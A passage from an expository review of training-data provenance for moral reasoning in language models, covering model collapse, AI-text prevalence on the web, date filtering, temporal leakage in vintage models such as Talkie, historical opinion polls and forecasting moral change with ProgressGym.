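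Later work has mostly narrowed the conditions under which collapse occurs. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training at a larger scale. Mixing natural text with rephrased text did no harm, but textbook-style synthetic text produced patterns like those of collapse. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on generated text for ten generations, and rare forms disappeared first. Sentence structure survived when they kept only the 70% of passages that scored highest on tests such as whether a question could be answered from the passage, but not when they kept a random 70%. A moral version of that filter would be much harder to build, because someone would have to decide which moral views to keep.

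Theorists still disagree about how little synthetic text can do damage. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving. Wang, Niu and Li (2026) prove a more hopeful result in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* If people keep adding new text in every round and nobody discards anything, the models converge on the human distribution, meaning the full range of human text in its true proportions. After t rounds, their bound on the error is proportional to t^(−min(p, α)), where α is the human share of each round's new text and p is the rate at which the method learns from clean data. When p and α are equal, the bound has an extra logarithmic factor. The bound can shrink very slowly. If one new text in ten is human and p is larger than 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as many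 rounds.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Guo and colleagues note that researchers have used eight definitions. Under one of them, a model avoids collapse if its error doesn't keep growing, but that model can still lose rare material or stop benefiting from more data.

### What collapse implies for moral content

None of these experiments measured moral judgment. The nearest result concerns political views. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained chains of small models on tweets by US senators, adding both generated and new human tweets in each round. Over the generations, the share of neutral tweets rose and the shares of extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing tweets fell. How the average shifted depended on the human data. Moderately left-wing collections drifted further left, while moderately right-wing ones ended up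 on the left. Although another language model rated the tweets' politics and the trained models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, the study shows that repeated training can change the balance of views as well as the quality of the prose.

The research gives some reason to expect that unusual moral positions would disappear before common ones, and good reason to keep human writing in the training data. It does not show that models trained on today's web will make worse moral judgments, or that the human writing has to be old. A new letter that a person wrote without AI help would serve the same purpose.

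A clean training set would not guarantee a wide range of moral answers either. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a survey of research on the narrowness of model output, researchers most consistently attribute this narrowness to the training that follows pretraining. A developer could therefore pretrain a model only on letters from before 2022 and still get a chatbot that gives nearly everyone the same reasons for and against euthanasia.

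Research on collapse also assumes that human text is a fixed standard, which is doubtful once people have talked to chatbots. Wang and colleagues show that models converge on a skewed version of the human data if the skew is the same in every round. Their proof treats the skew as a sampling problem, but it would also hold if the skew came from letters by people who had absorbed a chatbot's opinions. *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that keeping older data can clean a corpus but can't make the people who write new text independent again.

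The main theorem also assumes that the human distribution stays the same from round to round. But opinion on euthanasia changes, so the old letters that protect a model from collapse can also keep it repeating views that people have since given up.

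## Filtering text by date

Date filtering keeps or discards text by its date of writing, on the assumption that hardly anyone had a chatbot's help before chatbots were freely available. It uses the date because people can often find out when a text was written, even when it is hard to tell whether a chatbot helped write it.

### Why the line falls in 2022

Language models could already write fluent prose before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but few people used them. After the release, anyone with a web browser could have a chatbot write a letter to the editor.

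Measurements of the web support the choice of year. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) took 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from January 2019. They checked the pages with two AI-text detectors, which estimate from the wording alone whether a language model wrote or edited a text. The share of pages with AI text was near zero before 2022 and about 24% in August 2026. It grew by 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023, then by 4.6 points a year until January 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

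These figures are corrected estimates, because detectors make mistakes in both directions. The simplest correction is:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Here f is the share of human pages that the detector wrongly flags, and s is its sensitivity, the share of AI pages that it catches. Suppose a detector with an f of 4.5% and an s of 72% flags 20% of a sample. The true share of AI pages is then 15.5 divided by 67.5, or about 23%, which is higher than 20% because the detector misses more AI pages than it wrongly flags human ones. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model that combines both detectors and lets their error rates differ between kinds of page. There can have been hardly any AI text in 2019, but the model's estimates for that year range from 0.8% to 4.9% depending on the group of sites, so its later estimates may also be a few points too high.

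AI text is unevenly spread across the web. In August 2026 it was on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. The share was 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org, and about 6% for .edu and .gov. It also varied with link centrality, which measures how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are. The share was 11.6% in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the least central group, which is made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

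This pattern is a problem for anyone collecting moral data, because a bereavement group's website or a parish newsletter probably belongs to the least central group, where AI text is most common. Government and university pages contain less of it, but people seldom use them to write about personal failings such as letting a sister down. The estimates also exclude most social media and any page with less than 500 characters of text, and they count a whole comment thread as one document. We therefore can't use them to work out what share of replies on an advice forum came from a chatbot.

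In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots and found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of the pages from July 2026. That is about a third of what Visokay and colleagues estimated for English pages a month later. Both teams used Pangram's open detector, but they set its threshold differently. According to Pew's methodology, the 10% is the share of pages flagged, with no adjustment for AI text that the detector missed.

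That explains only part of the gap. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human pages and caught half of the AI pages, the corrected Pew figure would be about 18%. Pew's restriction to English can't explain the rest, since English pages contain more AI text than others. The choice of pages may explain some of it, because Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages and found AI text about twice as often on long pages as on short ones. The amount of AI text is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, but both studies date the rise to after ChatGPT's release and find .com pages the most affected.

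The share of new pages with signs of AI is more useful for judging a date filter than the share of all pages, because a snapshot of the web also contains many old pages. In its July 2026 sample, Pew Research Center found signs of AI on 35% of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. A cutoff at the release date therefore removes nearly two pages without such signs for every page with them.

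The exact day of the cutoff matters less than the year. Visokay and colleagues end their human-only period in January 2022, when the first models of the GPT-3.5 series came into circulation. Moving the cutoff later would let in little AI text at first. In Bestvater and colleagues' samples, the share of .com pages flagged as AI text was 1.1% in the second half of 2022, 1.6% in the first half of 2023 and 2.8% in the second. The share among newly written pages must have been higher.

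### Finding a date for every document

Anyone who filters a corpus by date has to decide which date counts, such as when a text was written or when it was published. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) assembled classical Chinese books for a model meant to contain no information from after 1840. Liu used the date of composition, so a book written in 1790 and first printed in 1900 could stay. The same rule suits moral data, because a letter written in 1955 records the views of 1955 even if it was first published last year.

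The next step is to find that date for each document, and careless guessing can ruin a corpus. In a first attempt, Liu assigned many books to whichever dynasty their opening lines named first. This placed the *Collected Works of Liang Qichao*, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. Only about 1.5% of the resulting corpus came from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, yet the corpus contained twentieth-century material.

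Some documents will remain undated. For a second attempt, Liu had a modern language model use the titles, catalogue entries and opening characters of 9,643 books to label each one "composed before 1840", "composed later", "modern critical edition" or "undeterminable". Liu dropped the 825 undeterminable books and acknowledges that this works against poorly documented genres. The loss would be far greater on the web, where only 10 to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a publication date in their code. A rule requiring a date would probably keep a newspaper's editorial on unpaid debts and discard a village club's notice about a member who owed money.

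Even an official date can be wrong. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918, mostly from scans in the Internet Archive. Thirteen of the scans came from lending collections, which hold modern editions, and the catalogue's date field did not identify any of them. Kocur therefore also searched the text for signs of a later date, such as the name Hitler or a copyright notice. Late years were poor evidence, because a scanning error had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia, and a loan from 1908 really did run until 1968. Kocur counted late years against a document only if it contained several and its spelling also looked modern.

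Translations cause a different error, because a catalogue may give the date of the original work rather than the translation. Kocur found 79 translations still in copyright that had passed the filter for this reason. The later text that Kocur could identify with certainty made up only 0.04% of the corpus, with an upper limit of 0.38% for that source. But a translator who writes "mistake" where an earlier one wrote "sin" changes the book's moral content.

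A correctly dated document can also contain later additions, such as a modern editor's preface. Liu deleted paragraphs that mentioned publishing houses, years in the Western calendar or emperors after 1850, which removed 0.16% of the text. Searching for the same markers again could only confirm that the deletion had worked, so Liu also searched for markers that the deletion rules did not use. Liu found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic and at least four books that were probably written after 1840.

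### One thread, three dates

A printed book stays as it was, but a web page can change for years after someone publishes it. It then has a publication date, a last-edit date and a crawl date, the day on which a crawler copied it. The thread about the cancelled house move, in which a man asked in March 2019 whether he had wronged his sister, might have this history:

| Crawl date | Publication date | Last edit | What the copy contains |
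|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 9 March 2019 | 12 March 2019 | The man's question and the replies |
| October 2021 | 9 March 2019 | 14 June 2021 | The same, plus his note that she has forgiven him |
| July 2024 | 9 March 2019 | 2 May 2024 | All of that, plus a reply that someone pasted from a chatbot in 2023 and a summary that the forum's software generated |

A filter that uses the publication date accepts all three copies, including the chatbot's reply. A filter that uses the date of the last edit or the crawl accepts only the first two.

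The crawl date is the safest of the three dates. Any text in a copy crawled in October 2021 must have existed by then, whatever dates the site gives. A publication date shows only when the page first appeared, and a last-edit date does not show which words changed. The best source for a pre-chatbot corpus is therefore the last copy crawled before the cutoff. Olmo 3 instead keeps the last-crawled copy overall, so an old thread could survive only in its 2024 version.

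If no crawler reached the thread before the cutoff, a filter based on crawl dates discards all of it, even though most of it dates from 2019. The corpus builder could instead split the page and keep or drop each post by its own date, much as Liu removed single paragraphs from old books. That would save the question and the early replies, if the forum also shows when people edited their posts.

### How later text gets in

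Temporal leakage is information from after the cutoff that gets into a corpus or model meant to exclude it. It is broader than contamination by AI text, since a reply that someone wrote in 2024 without AI help would still be leakage in a pre-2022 corpus. The best evidence about leakage comes from vintage models, which developers train only on text from before a chosen historical date. Researchers use them to study, for example, the language of a period or what people could have foreseen.

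In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of that text came from digitised books in Harvard Library's collections, and the rest included parliamentary debates and trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The scans contained library stamps, donors' names and catalogue numbers that librarians had added later, and processing had left web addresses and fragments of web code in the files. The researchers removed what they could with fixed rules.

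They missed that the catalogue sometimes dated every volume of a serial to the year the series began. A volume that mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 was included because its series, on American mineral resources, started in 1882. An early version of the model apparently learned that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. That is a serious leak for a model that might be used to study the moral outlook of 1913. A filter for web text could make the same error by dating every post on a blog to the year the blog began.

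Later training can also introduce modern influence, because people or models today usually write the sample questions and answers. Luo and colleagues took the answers from passages written before 1913. A program rejected any answer containing a word or number not found in its passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these answers, and people reviewed them. TypewriterLM then learned from these examples to write questions itself, which produced 287,860 more pairs after filtering. Another language model judged which pairs to keep, so present-day taste may have influenced the selection even where every word of an answer was old.

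To see whether the cutoff had held, the researchers measured how much later events surprised the model. They took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines, gave the model a description of each with its year, and calculated its bits per byte:

BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × B)

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token of the description, with the sign reversed. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits, and dividing by B, the length of the description in bytes, makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. A higher score means the model predicted the description less well. TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 on events before its cutoff and 1.604 on later ones. For a 100-byte description, the difference is about 37 bits, equivalent to correctly guessing 37 more coin tosses. The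 scores of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed fairly flat across the period.

The researchers also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. The TypewriterLM version with the larger set of sample questions gave the right year and a further correct detail for 0.1% of events after its cutoff. This is limited evidence against leakage, because the model did the same for just 6.2% of events before its cutoff and so might fail to recall leaked text too.

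Larger vintage models can also know about events after their cutoff. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, another team's 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly identified the US president of 1936. In their own test, Talkie recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff. It gave some correct detail about 0.9% of later events, but never also gave the right year.

A rise in surprise doesn't prove that a corpus is clean either. Liu compared the surprise of the Chinese model with that of a modern one on official annals compiled long after 1840. The Chinese model's surprise, relative to the modern model's, was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. But the rise began around 1820, because the court chronicles that dominated the corpus's Qing-dynasty material ended there. The test measured which records the model was trained on. None of Liu's tests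 on the model detected the late notes and books that the search of the corpus had found.

Such leaks are even harder to find in moral text. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have entered their model unnoticed. A corpus meant to end in 2022 has the same weakness. A search can find a reply from 2024 that mentions a recent election, but "plans change, and late notice is what hurts people" could come from any year. That sentence can be reliably excluded only if there is a trustworthy record of when someone copied it.

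### Excluding newer text or giving it less weight

A developer could favour older text without discarding everything after the cutoff, by repeating some sources and using less of others. Developers routinely do this with training corpora. Liu, for instance, repeated the oldest Chinese texts up to 2.5 times and halved the share of the religious canons.

Suppose half of a corpus dates from before ChatGPT and half from after it, and 35% of the newer half is AI text. AI text makes up 17.5% of the whole. If the model trains on the older half four times and on the newer half once, the AI share of its training text falls to 7%. The results of Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that repeating text so few times does little harm to the model's performance. Excluding the newer half would bring the share to zero, but the model would learn nothing from what people wrote after 2022.

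Whether weighting or strict exclusion is better depends on the purpose. For a general model, a small share of AI text may be harmless, and research on model collapse suggests that keeping plenty of human text matters more than removing every generated page. Weighting also preserves some discussion of moral questions that arose after the cutoff. A researcher who wants to know what people thought before chatbots could advise them needs strict exclusion, because repeating the old letters would not remove a chatbot's opinion from the new ones.

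### Old pages as a standard for detectors

Old text already works well for testing AI detectors. Anyone who measures AI text has to know how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, which requires a large collection of writing that is certainly human. Visokay and colleagues used the 30 snapshots in their sample that date from before January 2022. Almost nothing in them could be AI text, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

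The detectors did worse on these pages than on the usual test collections. The researchers had set both to flag 1% of the human English texts in one such collection. On 1.3 million old English web pages, Pangram's open detector flagged 4.5% and Binoculars flagged 3.0%. The error rates also varied by kind of page. Pangram's detector wrongly flagged 5.2% of .com pages and 2.2% of .edu pages, while Binoculars flagged 3.0% and 4.9%, respectively. On pages that mixed English with another language, Pangram's error rate rose to 28.5%. Without the old pages, the researchers would have mistaken many of these false flags for real detections of AI text.

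Some of the flagged pages could in principle have been early machine writing. To check, the researchers ran Pangram's more accurate commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. The open detector had flagged 1,593 of them, but the commercial one flagged only two, and neither was among the 1,593. Any AI text among the old pages would make the detectors seem less accurate than they are and so lower the later estimates.

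This use works because the old pages only have to be written by humans and resemble the pages under study; their opinions don't have to be current. The resemblance may weaken with time, since people who read a lot of chatbot prose may begin to write like it, and a detector would then mistake their writing for a chatbot's more often than it did for writers in 2021. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates shift once after the old period, but the size of the shift they allow is largely an assumption. Checking it would require new writing that is known to be human.

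## Older books and records as moral data

Anyone who doubts that people wrote all the text from 2021 can set an earlier cutoff. That gives more assurance that the text is human, but the morality in it is more dated. Nearly all the assurance comes from stopping before ChatGPT, while the morality gets further from today's with each decade the cutoff moves back.

### What an earlier cutoff gains

Moving the cutoff date from 2021 back to 1930 can remove very little AI text, because there was very little before 2021. Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector on old web pages, and it flagged about one in ten thousand as containing AI text. Even if it missed nine AI pages for every one it caught, only about one page in a thousand would contain AI text.

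An earlier cutoff excludes other machine-made text, such as machine translations and mass-produced public comments, but it doesn't exclude insincere writing, which people produced long before computers. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) extracted the text of nearly 1.5 million newspaper scans from the Boston Public Library, dated 1795 to 1930. Advertisements made up about a third of the text. A grateful mother's letter in a cough-syrup advertisement, for example, may have been written by a person but express nothing that anyone believed.

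Digitizing old print can add machine-written text to it. Nobody stored text digitally in 1930, so a program has to read it from scans. Conventional programs make many mistakes. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford report in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that a model trained on text from these programs reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer programs that read the image with a language model are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that these programs sometimes inserted modern facts.

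Cargnelutti and colleagues used one of these newer programs on the Boston newspapers. Such a program correctly supplied the missing letters in a damaged notice about storage rooms, but the researchers warn that the same guessing can introduce errors. If it guesses a missing word in a smudged sermon, the transcription is contaminated with the program's own text. The Boston dataset also includes a conventional program's output, so readers can compare the two.

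### One question from 1936 to 2025

Surveys show more clearly than books how an early cutoff misses later changes in moral views. In 1936 and again in 1938, Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of "a married woman earning money in business or industry" if her husband could support her. Other pollsters later took up the question, and SSRIC, a social-science teaching group at California State University, has collected some of the later figures for disapproval. YouGov's *Tracking Americans' opinion on women from the 1930s to today* reports the most recent result, from a survey of 1,119 adult citizens in October 2025.

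| Year | Approve | Disapprove | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 18% | 72% | Gallup |
| 1938 | 22% | 78% | Gallup |
| 1969 | 55% | 40% | Gallup |
| 1972 | not given | 34% | SSRIC |
| 1982 | not given | 24% | SSRIC |
| 1993 | 86% | not given | YouGov |
| 1994 | not given | 19% | SSRIC |
| 2025 | 88% | not given | YouGov |

A corpus that ends in 1930 comes from a society where, as far as anyone can tell, a large majority disapproved of something that 88% of Americans now accept. On this point, a corpus that ends in 2021 should be close to current opinion, since approval had already reached 86% in 1993.

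The figures are only roughly comparable, but this doesn't come close to explaining a rise from 18% to 88%. Our World in Data's *What percentage of the US public approves of working wives* (2017) notes that the wording varied before 1972, and PBS's *Women at Work* gives a different wording even for 1936, one that asks whether a married woman "should" earn money. For 1938, SSRIC reports three points less disapproval than Gallup. YouGov says support has fallen slightly, although its new figure is two points above the one it quotes for 1993, a difference well within the margin of error.

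Circumstances may explain some of it. According to Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women*, the firm's founder, George Gallup, pointed out in 1969 that the first poll took place during the Great Depression, when women would have been competing with men for scarce jobs. The General Social Survey's *feworkif* question came close to testing this in 1977, forty years after the first poll, by asking about a married woman holding a job "if there is a limited number of jobs". Of the 1,530 respondents, 62% disapproved, around twice the share who disapproved in response to the usual question in the same decade.

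The journalist Erin Blakemore reports that in 1930 Frances Perkins, then New York State's labour commissioner, called the woman who worked for pin money, or small luxuries, "a menace to society" because she competed with women who needed the wage. Few people would now endorse that verdict, but many would still see some force in the reason, that a person who doesn't need a scarce job takes it from someone who does. A model that learned only the verdict would be out of date. Knowing the reason as well lets a reader ask whether jobs are scarce now.

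### Who is missing from the archive

Books from university libraries supply most of the text for some vintage models, including TypewriterLM. Writing a book took some education and free time, and publishing it usually took a publisher who expected it to sell. *GPT and Prejudice* (Mahran and Simbeck, 2025) trained a small model on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including Jane Austen and George Eliot. It then searched the model's internal activity for eleven themes, such as duty, class and scandal, and found that gender and kinship were the most prominent. These novelists wrote a great deal about whom a woman could marry and what could happen if she refused, but the housemaids who appear in such novels did not write any of them.

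Newspapers cover everyday life more closely, but mostly in one place. In the Boston collection, 97.6% of the items are in English and 1.2% are in Yiddish, the next most common language. Boston is mentioned 8.7 million times, more than twice as often as New York. The software that counted names listed God as the third most frequent person, after Smith and Brown, so the collection must contain plenty of religion. However, its most common subjects are business reports and commercial advertising.

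Parliamentary debates contain long moral arguments with a named speaker and an exact date, which is better provenance than almost any web page has. But only members could speak, and women could not sit in the British House of Commons until 1918, so its earlier debates about divorce or women's working hours consist entirely of men's speeches.

Trial records hold the words of servants, street sellers and thieves who left no writing of their own. They were answering questions in court, sometimes at risk of being hanged, and a shorthand writer and a publisher decided how much of their testimony to print. A maid accused of stealing a spoon had good reason to call theft wicked, whether or not she believed it.

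The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose two groups are equally large, but members of one are half as likely as members of the other to write something, to get it printed, to have a library keep it and to have someone scan it. The disadvantaged group then leaves one sixteenth as much text as the other, so it supplies about 6% of the archive despite being half the population.

Scanning alone can narrow a collection sharply. Nearly four fifths of the text in Kocur's Polish corpus came from one institution, the Jagiellonian Digital Library, and 94% of the scanned documents were issues of periodicals. The Polish National Library's press holdings are absent because its server blocked access in the summer of 2026. Scans can also be so garbled that a dissenting letter preserved in a library for a century reaches a model as nonsense. Kocur tried to correct twenty short, randomly chosen passages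 by hand but could not repair nine of them, in some cases because the software had interleaved the lines of neighbouring columns.

### How vintage models answer moral questions

Talkie, the largest vintage language model its makers know of, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues ended the corpus on 31 December 1930, a date with no moral significance, because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

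*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared how Talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern model, completed unfinished sentences about twelve moral topics, most of them from old opinion polls. Each model gave a one-word verdict, then a reason of at most twelve words. Talkie called the death penalty for murder justifiable because "murder is a crime so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". It also called striking or spanking a child who misbehaves justifiable, because this prevents him from doing worse. It called marriage between a man and a woman of different races "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve topics.

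These completions are less representative than they look. The researchers drew 26 for each sentence and chose one that was coherent and that a participant might guess, usually one that gave the more common verdict. Talkie's verdicts on spanking and euthanasia were split, so the chosen answer on spanking shows only one side. Yakura and colleagues also deliberately picked contested topics, and they caution against treating the twelve as a sample of morality in general.

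Present-day models may have influenced the answers too. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and other books of the period. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its responses and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. An earlier, smaller Talkie spoke in lists after such training. *Time Machine Experiments* is inconsistent about whether its completions came from the conversational version, since it describes the model as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction tuning in another.

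Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's verdicts on eight of the topics with the oldest available polls, and five agreed. Coin tosses would match at least five of the polls more than a third of the time. No poll is old enough for a proper test, because Gallup's began in 1935. The researchers warn that the model does not establish what people of the period believed. They think it extrapolates from what people wrote and others preserved, which over-represents the literate and well connected.

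Kocur's Polish models, trained on text from 1800 to 1918, readily reproduced the prejudice of that period. When prompted with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a smaller model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of hostile journalism. The largest model wrote something like a population study, but its numbers were made up and contradictory. It gave 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and, three lines away, 82,000 Jews in the whole province.

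That prompt named the topic, so the result shows only that a user can draw such text out. Kocur also gave the largest model 2,577 neutral openings, and it mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in about 12% of its continuations. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. That would mean roughly 1% of all the continuations were prejudiced, though with so few readings the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Five modern language models applied the same written criterion to a similar set, and their rates differed by a factor of six. Someone who used an automatic judge to remove prejudice from an old corpus would therefore get a very different corpus depending on the judge.

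### What people conclude from a voice of 1930

The Berlin group built its sentences for an experiment on whether contact with old text would weaken people's belief that past generations were more moral than their own. Psychologists have found that people tend to believe this, although repeated surveys show little sign of moral decline. Yakura and colleagues recruited 240 adults in Britain and the United States, randomly assigned each to Talkie or GPT-5.5, and registered their plan in advance. Participants talked with their model and tried to predict its answers to four of the sentences, with feedback after each attempt.

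Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good, both today and a hundred years ago. The score is the rating for today minus the rating for the past, so a negative score means the participant perceives decline. In the Talkie group the average moved from -0.80 to 0.07, so the perceived decline disappeared. In the GPT-5.5 group it moved from -0.61 to -0.54. The change in the Talkie group came from a lower opinion of people a century ago, whose rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66, rather than a higher opinion of people today.

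The effect is clear, but the researchers measured it only minutes after the conversation. They also told the Talkie group that its model came from the past, which may have contributed to the effect. A harder problem is that participants read answers about race, spanking and women's roles, and then lowered their opinion of how much people had valued kindness and honesty. A man who opposed interracial marriage in 1930 may have cared about honesty as much as anyone does now. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of topics may have caused part of the change. The experiment shows that old text can change how people see the past, but not whether their new view is more accurate.

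### Dissenters whose views later prevailed

Old archives also contain moral views that the majority didn't hold. In 1787 Quobna Ottobah Cugoano, who had survived slavery in Grenada, published a book in London that demanded an end to slavery and the slave trade. Mary Wollstonecraft argued in 1792 that women seemed less rational than men largely because nobody educated them to reason. In a work published in 1789, Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

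These writers are the best reason not to dismiss old text as out of date. They often argued from premises their opponents already accepted. Most of Bentham's readers would have agreed that a person's pain counts against an action, and he asked why an animal's pain should not. Such an argument can be useful long after its author's death, even on questions the author never considered. Readers can therefore use an archive to work out a moral view that hardly anyone held when its last texts were added.

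The case for working wives was also in print before Talkie's cutoff, years before Gallup's 18% figure. Coyle (1928), a book from the Young Women's Christian Association's press, has chapters on the effects on the home and children and on whether a second salary is necessary. It reprints part of a magazine article, "Meditations of a Wage-Earning Wife". A January 1929 newspaper article, *Wage-Earning Wives*, put the share of married American women who were breadwinners at nine in a hundred and described a small but growing number who had succeeded in business or a profession.

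### Finding them without hindsight

A language model learns mostly by volume. Suppose that a share ε of the passages that judge slavery condemn it, and that nothing else in the text distinguishes them. If the model gives condemnation a probability q, its average prediction error is

L(q) = −ε ln q − (1 − ε) ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when ε/q equals (1 − ε)/(1 − q), which means q = ε. If 4% of the passages condemn slavery, a perfectly trained model will condemn it in one answer out of 25. A researcher who draws 25 answers has a 36% chance of seeing no condemnation, and one who keeps only the most common verdict will never report any. The model can still produce the condemnation, but nothing marks it as better than any other rare opinion.

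The volume of text isn't even a reliable measure of what most people thought. A man who took it for granted that wives stayed at home had much less reason to write a book about it than a wife who had lost her post. Where a remark appears in a text also matters, because data cleaning can remove it. Bentham's remark on animals is a footnote of a few hundred words in a long treatise on law. Mahran and Simbeck removed prefaces and footnotes when they cleaned their novels. That is reasonable for novels, but it would delete the passage for which many people now remember Bentham's book.

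Favouring minority views would be an unreliable rule for the learner, because most minority views have not prevailed, and some that gained ground did great harm. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century also thought of themselves as reformers ahead of their time. Trusting people who were right about other things works little better. Perkins was a labour reformer who spent years trying to improve working women's conditions, but she shared the majority's view of wives who worked without needing the money.

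Giving extra weight to the testimony of those who bear the consequences of a practice might help. Cugoano knew things about slavery that a London merchant did not. This rule would give more weight to enslaved people and working wives, and we could apply it without knowing how the disputes ended. But it depends on a moral judgment about whose experience counts, and it would leave out animals because they leave no testimony.

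Weighing the quality of arguments seems more promising. A model could look for conclusions that follow from widely shared premises, and for people who apply a principle to themselves but not to others. But defenders of slavery also argued carefully, from scripture and property law, and a model that learned what makes a good argument from the same archive might rate the most common arguments highest. Still, judging arguments without hindsight can't be impossible, because Wollstonecraft persuaded some of her contemporaries.

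Testing a model on this would be hard because a collection of old texts can still reflect later moral judgments. A 1930 cutoff would not work for slavery, since American writers had by then had 65 years to get used to its abolition. Even with an 1800 cutoff, the surviving books are partly those that later generations wanted to keep, reprint and scan. A forgotten pamphleteer with an equally unpopular cause was less likely to reach the archive than Wollstonecraft was. Filtering by date would not remove this bias, because all the surviving texts were written before the cutoff.

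A learner without hindsight could also look at which way opinion was already moving. A pollster in 1938 would have had two figures on working wives, 18% and 22%.

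## Predicting moral change from historical text

A straight line through the 1936 and 1938 figures rises two points a year and reaches 84% in 1969. Actual approval that year was 55%, so the line is only slightly closer than a guess of no change. It gets the direction right, although some of the four-point rise may have been chance. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines a similar problem in the feedback people give to AI systems.

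An archive records many changes in moral opinion. If a model could learn from it how moral views change and project them forward, the archive could stay useful after its last text. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt at this in *ProgressGym*. They worry that a model trained on today's judgments will reinforce today's mistakes, so they propose "progress alignment", training models to imitate the way moral views have improved over time.

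### A model for each century

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and laws. Legal and administrative documents make up a little over two thirds of it by length. For each of the nine centuries, they took Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, and trained it further on that century's text. They use each model's answers to moral questions as a proxy for the answers people of that century would have given.

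Nineteen numbers describe each model's values. Some measure how often it keeps to a rule, such as not deceiving people, and others measure how much weight it gives to concerns such as group loyalty. The numbers come from its answers to 5,104 questions based on modern questionnaires. GPT-4 removed questions that seemed tied to a particular period, but one published example is still about whether to give a professor a false excuse for missing a graded assignment, which is poorly suited to a model of the thirteenth century.

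ProgressGym sets three tasks that each move forward one century at a time. In the first, called "following," an AI model learns from the current century's answers, and its score depends on how closely its values match that century's. In the second, "predicting," it learns from the same answers, but its score also depends on how closely its values match those of other centuries, with later ones weighted more. In the third, "co-evolving," the stand-in for humanity also learns from the AI model. At each step, the researchers train the stand-in on the next century's answers and then on the AI model's, so a backward-looking AI model can slow the stand-in's development. They then compare the result with the actual sequence of centuries.

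### Extending the line

The simplest method just trains on each century's answers as they arrive. The alternative is to extrapolate the answers first and train on the forecast. An appendix to the paper gives the formula:

F(n + K) = Σ F(j) × Π (n + K − k)/(j − k)

F(j) is the training signal from century j, n is the current century, K is the number of centuries ahead being forecast, and M is the order of the extrapolation. The sum runs over the latest M + 1 centuries, and for each century j the product runs over the other M centuries, k. At order 0 the forecast repeats the latest century's signal, at order 1 it follows a straight line through the last two, and at order 2 it follows a parabola through the last three.

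The same arithmetic applies to percentages. If support for a practice was 20% in one century and 50% in the next, the first-order forecast one century ahead is 2 × 50 − 20, or 80%. Two centuries ahead it is 3 × 50 − 2 × 20, or 110%, which is impossible. Extrapolating the logarithm of the odds avoids this and gives 80% and then 94%, but it still assumes that whatever drove the change will continue.

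ProgressGym works with pairs of answers instead of percentages. Each century's preference counts as +1 or −1. A preference with a forecast of 3 appears three times in the training data, and the maximum is five. A first-order forecast one century ahead is 2F(n) − F(n − 1), which always has the same sign as the latest answer. It can therefore give more weight to a view that has just changed, but it can't predict a change that hasn't begun.

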